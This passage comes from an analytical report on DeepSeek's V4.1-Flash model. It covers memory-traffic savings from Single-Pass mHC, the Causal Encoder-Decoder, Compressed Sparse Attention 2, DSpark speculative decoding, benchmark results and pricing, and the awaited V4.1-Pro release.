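Because the chip already has these weights when it starts, it can process the streams piece by piece in a single pass, updating each piece, blending it into the layer's input and adding it to the running totals for the next set of weights.

The saving is in memory traffic. The table counts the lists of numbers the chip reads and writes per token at each step. Each list is as long as one stream (5,120 numbers in V4.1-Flash), and *n* is the number of streams.

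| Version | Lists moved | With four streams |
|---|---|---|
| mHC with V4's software | 4*n* + 4 | 20 |
| mHC with the new fused kernel | 3*n* + 2 | 14 |
| Single-Pass mHC with the new fused kernel | 2*n* + 2 | 10 |

Ten lists is the minimum for four streams, because the chip has to read the four streams and the last layer's output, then write four new streams and the next layer's input. DeepSeek correctly reports that it halved the traffic, but better software saved six of the ten lists and the change to the method saved only four. By the same formula, a single stream would need four lists, so four streams still require two and a half times as much traffic.

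The drawback is that the read-in weights are slightly out of date. DeepSeek reports a negligible loss of quality but gives no figures. The claim is believable because Huawei's researchers had found that V4-Flash worked almost as well with fixed average mixing in its early layers, although they tested the mixing matrix, not the read-in weights. DeepSeek kept its older kernels for pre-training, so the saving applies when people use the finished model. The 6.7% that mHC added to training time probably hasn't changed much.

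The parts of the design that DeepSeek kept are at least as informative. V4.1-Flash still has four streams and 20 Sinkhorn-Knopp rounds, although by September outside researchers had published several exact replacements for those rounds and looser versions of the constraint. DeepSeek's engineers evidently cared more about reducing data movement than about small errors in the column sums. They also report that V4.1-Flash trained without instability, whereas V4 had repeated loss spikes during training. V4.1-Flash's experts still have the limits on extreme values that DeepSeek introduced in V4, so the improvement isn't all due to mHC, but the approximate matrices clearly did no serious harm.

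### What nobody could have read about in advance

The biggest change in V4.1-Flash, which DeepSeek calls a Causal Encoder-Decoder, had not appeared in any earlier DeepSeek paper. A model normally passes every token of a prompt through every layer, storing entries for later use. In V4.1-Flash, the full prompt goes through only the first 20 layers, and the model calculates most of the stored entries for the last 20 layers directly from the output of the twentieth. Only the final 128 tokens also go through the last 20 layers, to supply the local attention there. The model therefore uses 8 billion parameters for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes, which suits agents because they read far more than they write.

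Skipping the upper half should nearly double the speed at which the model reads a prompt. But LMSYS (2026), whose members develop software for running models, measured speedups of 1.56 times on eight Nvidia H200 chips and 1.37 times on four GB300s, with prompts of about 8,000 tokens. The shortcut is an approximation, but the model got 453 of 480 attempts at competition mathematics right with or without it.

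DeepSeek credits the basic idea to YOCO, a 2024 design from outside the company in which the upper half of a model reuses entries stored by the lower half. *Context Compaction for World Models* (2026) calls DeepSeek's version novel but descended from such designs. A reader might have guessed from work across the field, but not from DeepSeek's papers alone, that DeepSeek would try something like it.

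V4.1-Flash also introduced Compressed Sparse Attention 2. V4 alternated two kinds of attention, and most of its layers kept their own stored entries for the whole text. V4.1-Flash uses one kind, and only four of its 38 layers with long-range attention produce such entries. The others reuse those entries, and most also reuse the list of which entries to look at. DeepSeek also stores the entries as four-bit numbers. Together these changes cut storage to 890 bytes per token, about a quarter of what V4-Flash needed, so a million tokens need less than one gigabyte.

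| Part of V4.1-Flash | Had DeepSeek published it before September 2026? |
|---|---|
| Engram | Yes, in January 2026 |
| mHC | Yes, in December 2025, but not the Single-Pass version |
| DSpark | Yes, in July 2026 |
| Causal Encoder-Decoder | No, though outsiders had published a forerunner |
| Compressed Sparse Attention 2 | No, though it extends V4's attention |

DSpark speeds up text generation by having a small add-on model guess the next five tokens at once. The main model then checks several of the guesses together, which is faster than producing them one by one. DSpark also estimates how likely each guess is to be right, and has the main model check fewer of them when the servers are busy. It went from paper to product in about two months, but this report includes it only because DeepSeek used it, so adding it to the count of successful method papers would be a mistake.

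### V4-Pro's replacement and the wait for V4.1-Pro

DeepSeek (2026) introduced V4.1-Flash as the "smallest model in our new architecture family" and announced that it would phase out V4-Pro. From 14 September until V4.1-Pro was ready, it would send all V4-Pro requests to V4.1-Flash and charge Flash's lower price. The Next Web's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model* treated this as the end of the flagship, a month after DeepSeek released V4-Pro's official version.

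V4.1-Flash was smaller than V4-Pro but better at most of the work people were paying for. On DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, it solved 74.2% of the tasks, against 62.7% for V4-Pro and 74.0% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. It was weaker on the hardest problems, scoring 31.2% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 while Opus 5 scored 51.8%, and DeepSeek conceded that it still trailed GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5. Early outside tests pointed to better value for money but not a clear lead in intelligence, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (Franzen, 2026). Output cost $0.60 per million tokens off-peak, less than a third of V4-Pro's August price.

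DeepSeek released a test version before V4.1-Flash, as it had with R1 and V3.2. Its list of releases shows V4-Flash-Vision-Exp, an experimental model that could process images, on 21 August, 20 days before V4.1-Flash, which had the same ability. The earlier test versions had appeared about two months ahead, so the order of releases has been more consistent than the time between them.

The list has one later entry, an update called V4.1-Flash-1017 on 17 October. On 10 November it still had no V4.1-Pro and no R2.

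V4.1-Pro is a safer forecast than R2 was, because DeepSeek itself has named it. It will very likely have Engram and Single-Pass mHC if V4.1-Flash is the smallest of a family. But DeepSeek gave no date. On 8 November, the Chinese technology site 快科技 reported in *期待已久的大的终于出现了* (2026) that the company had begun testing V4.1-Pro on some users, and repeated hopes that it would launch the following week. The site's main evidence was a developer's private test in which the current V4-Pro service completed 32 of 50 tasks, up from 24 for the August version.

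The developer may have got that result from the October update of V4.1-Flash, if DeepSeek was still redirecting V4-Pro requests as it had announced. The hoped-for launch week passed, and neither V4.1-Pro nor R2 appears to have come out by 6 December 2026.
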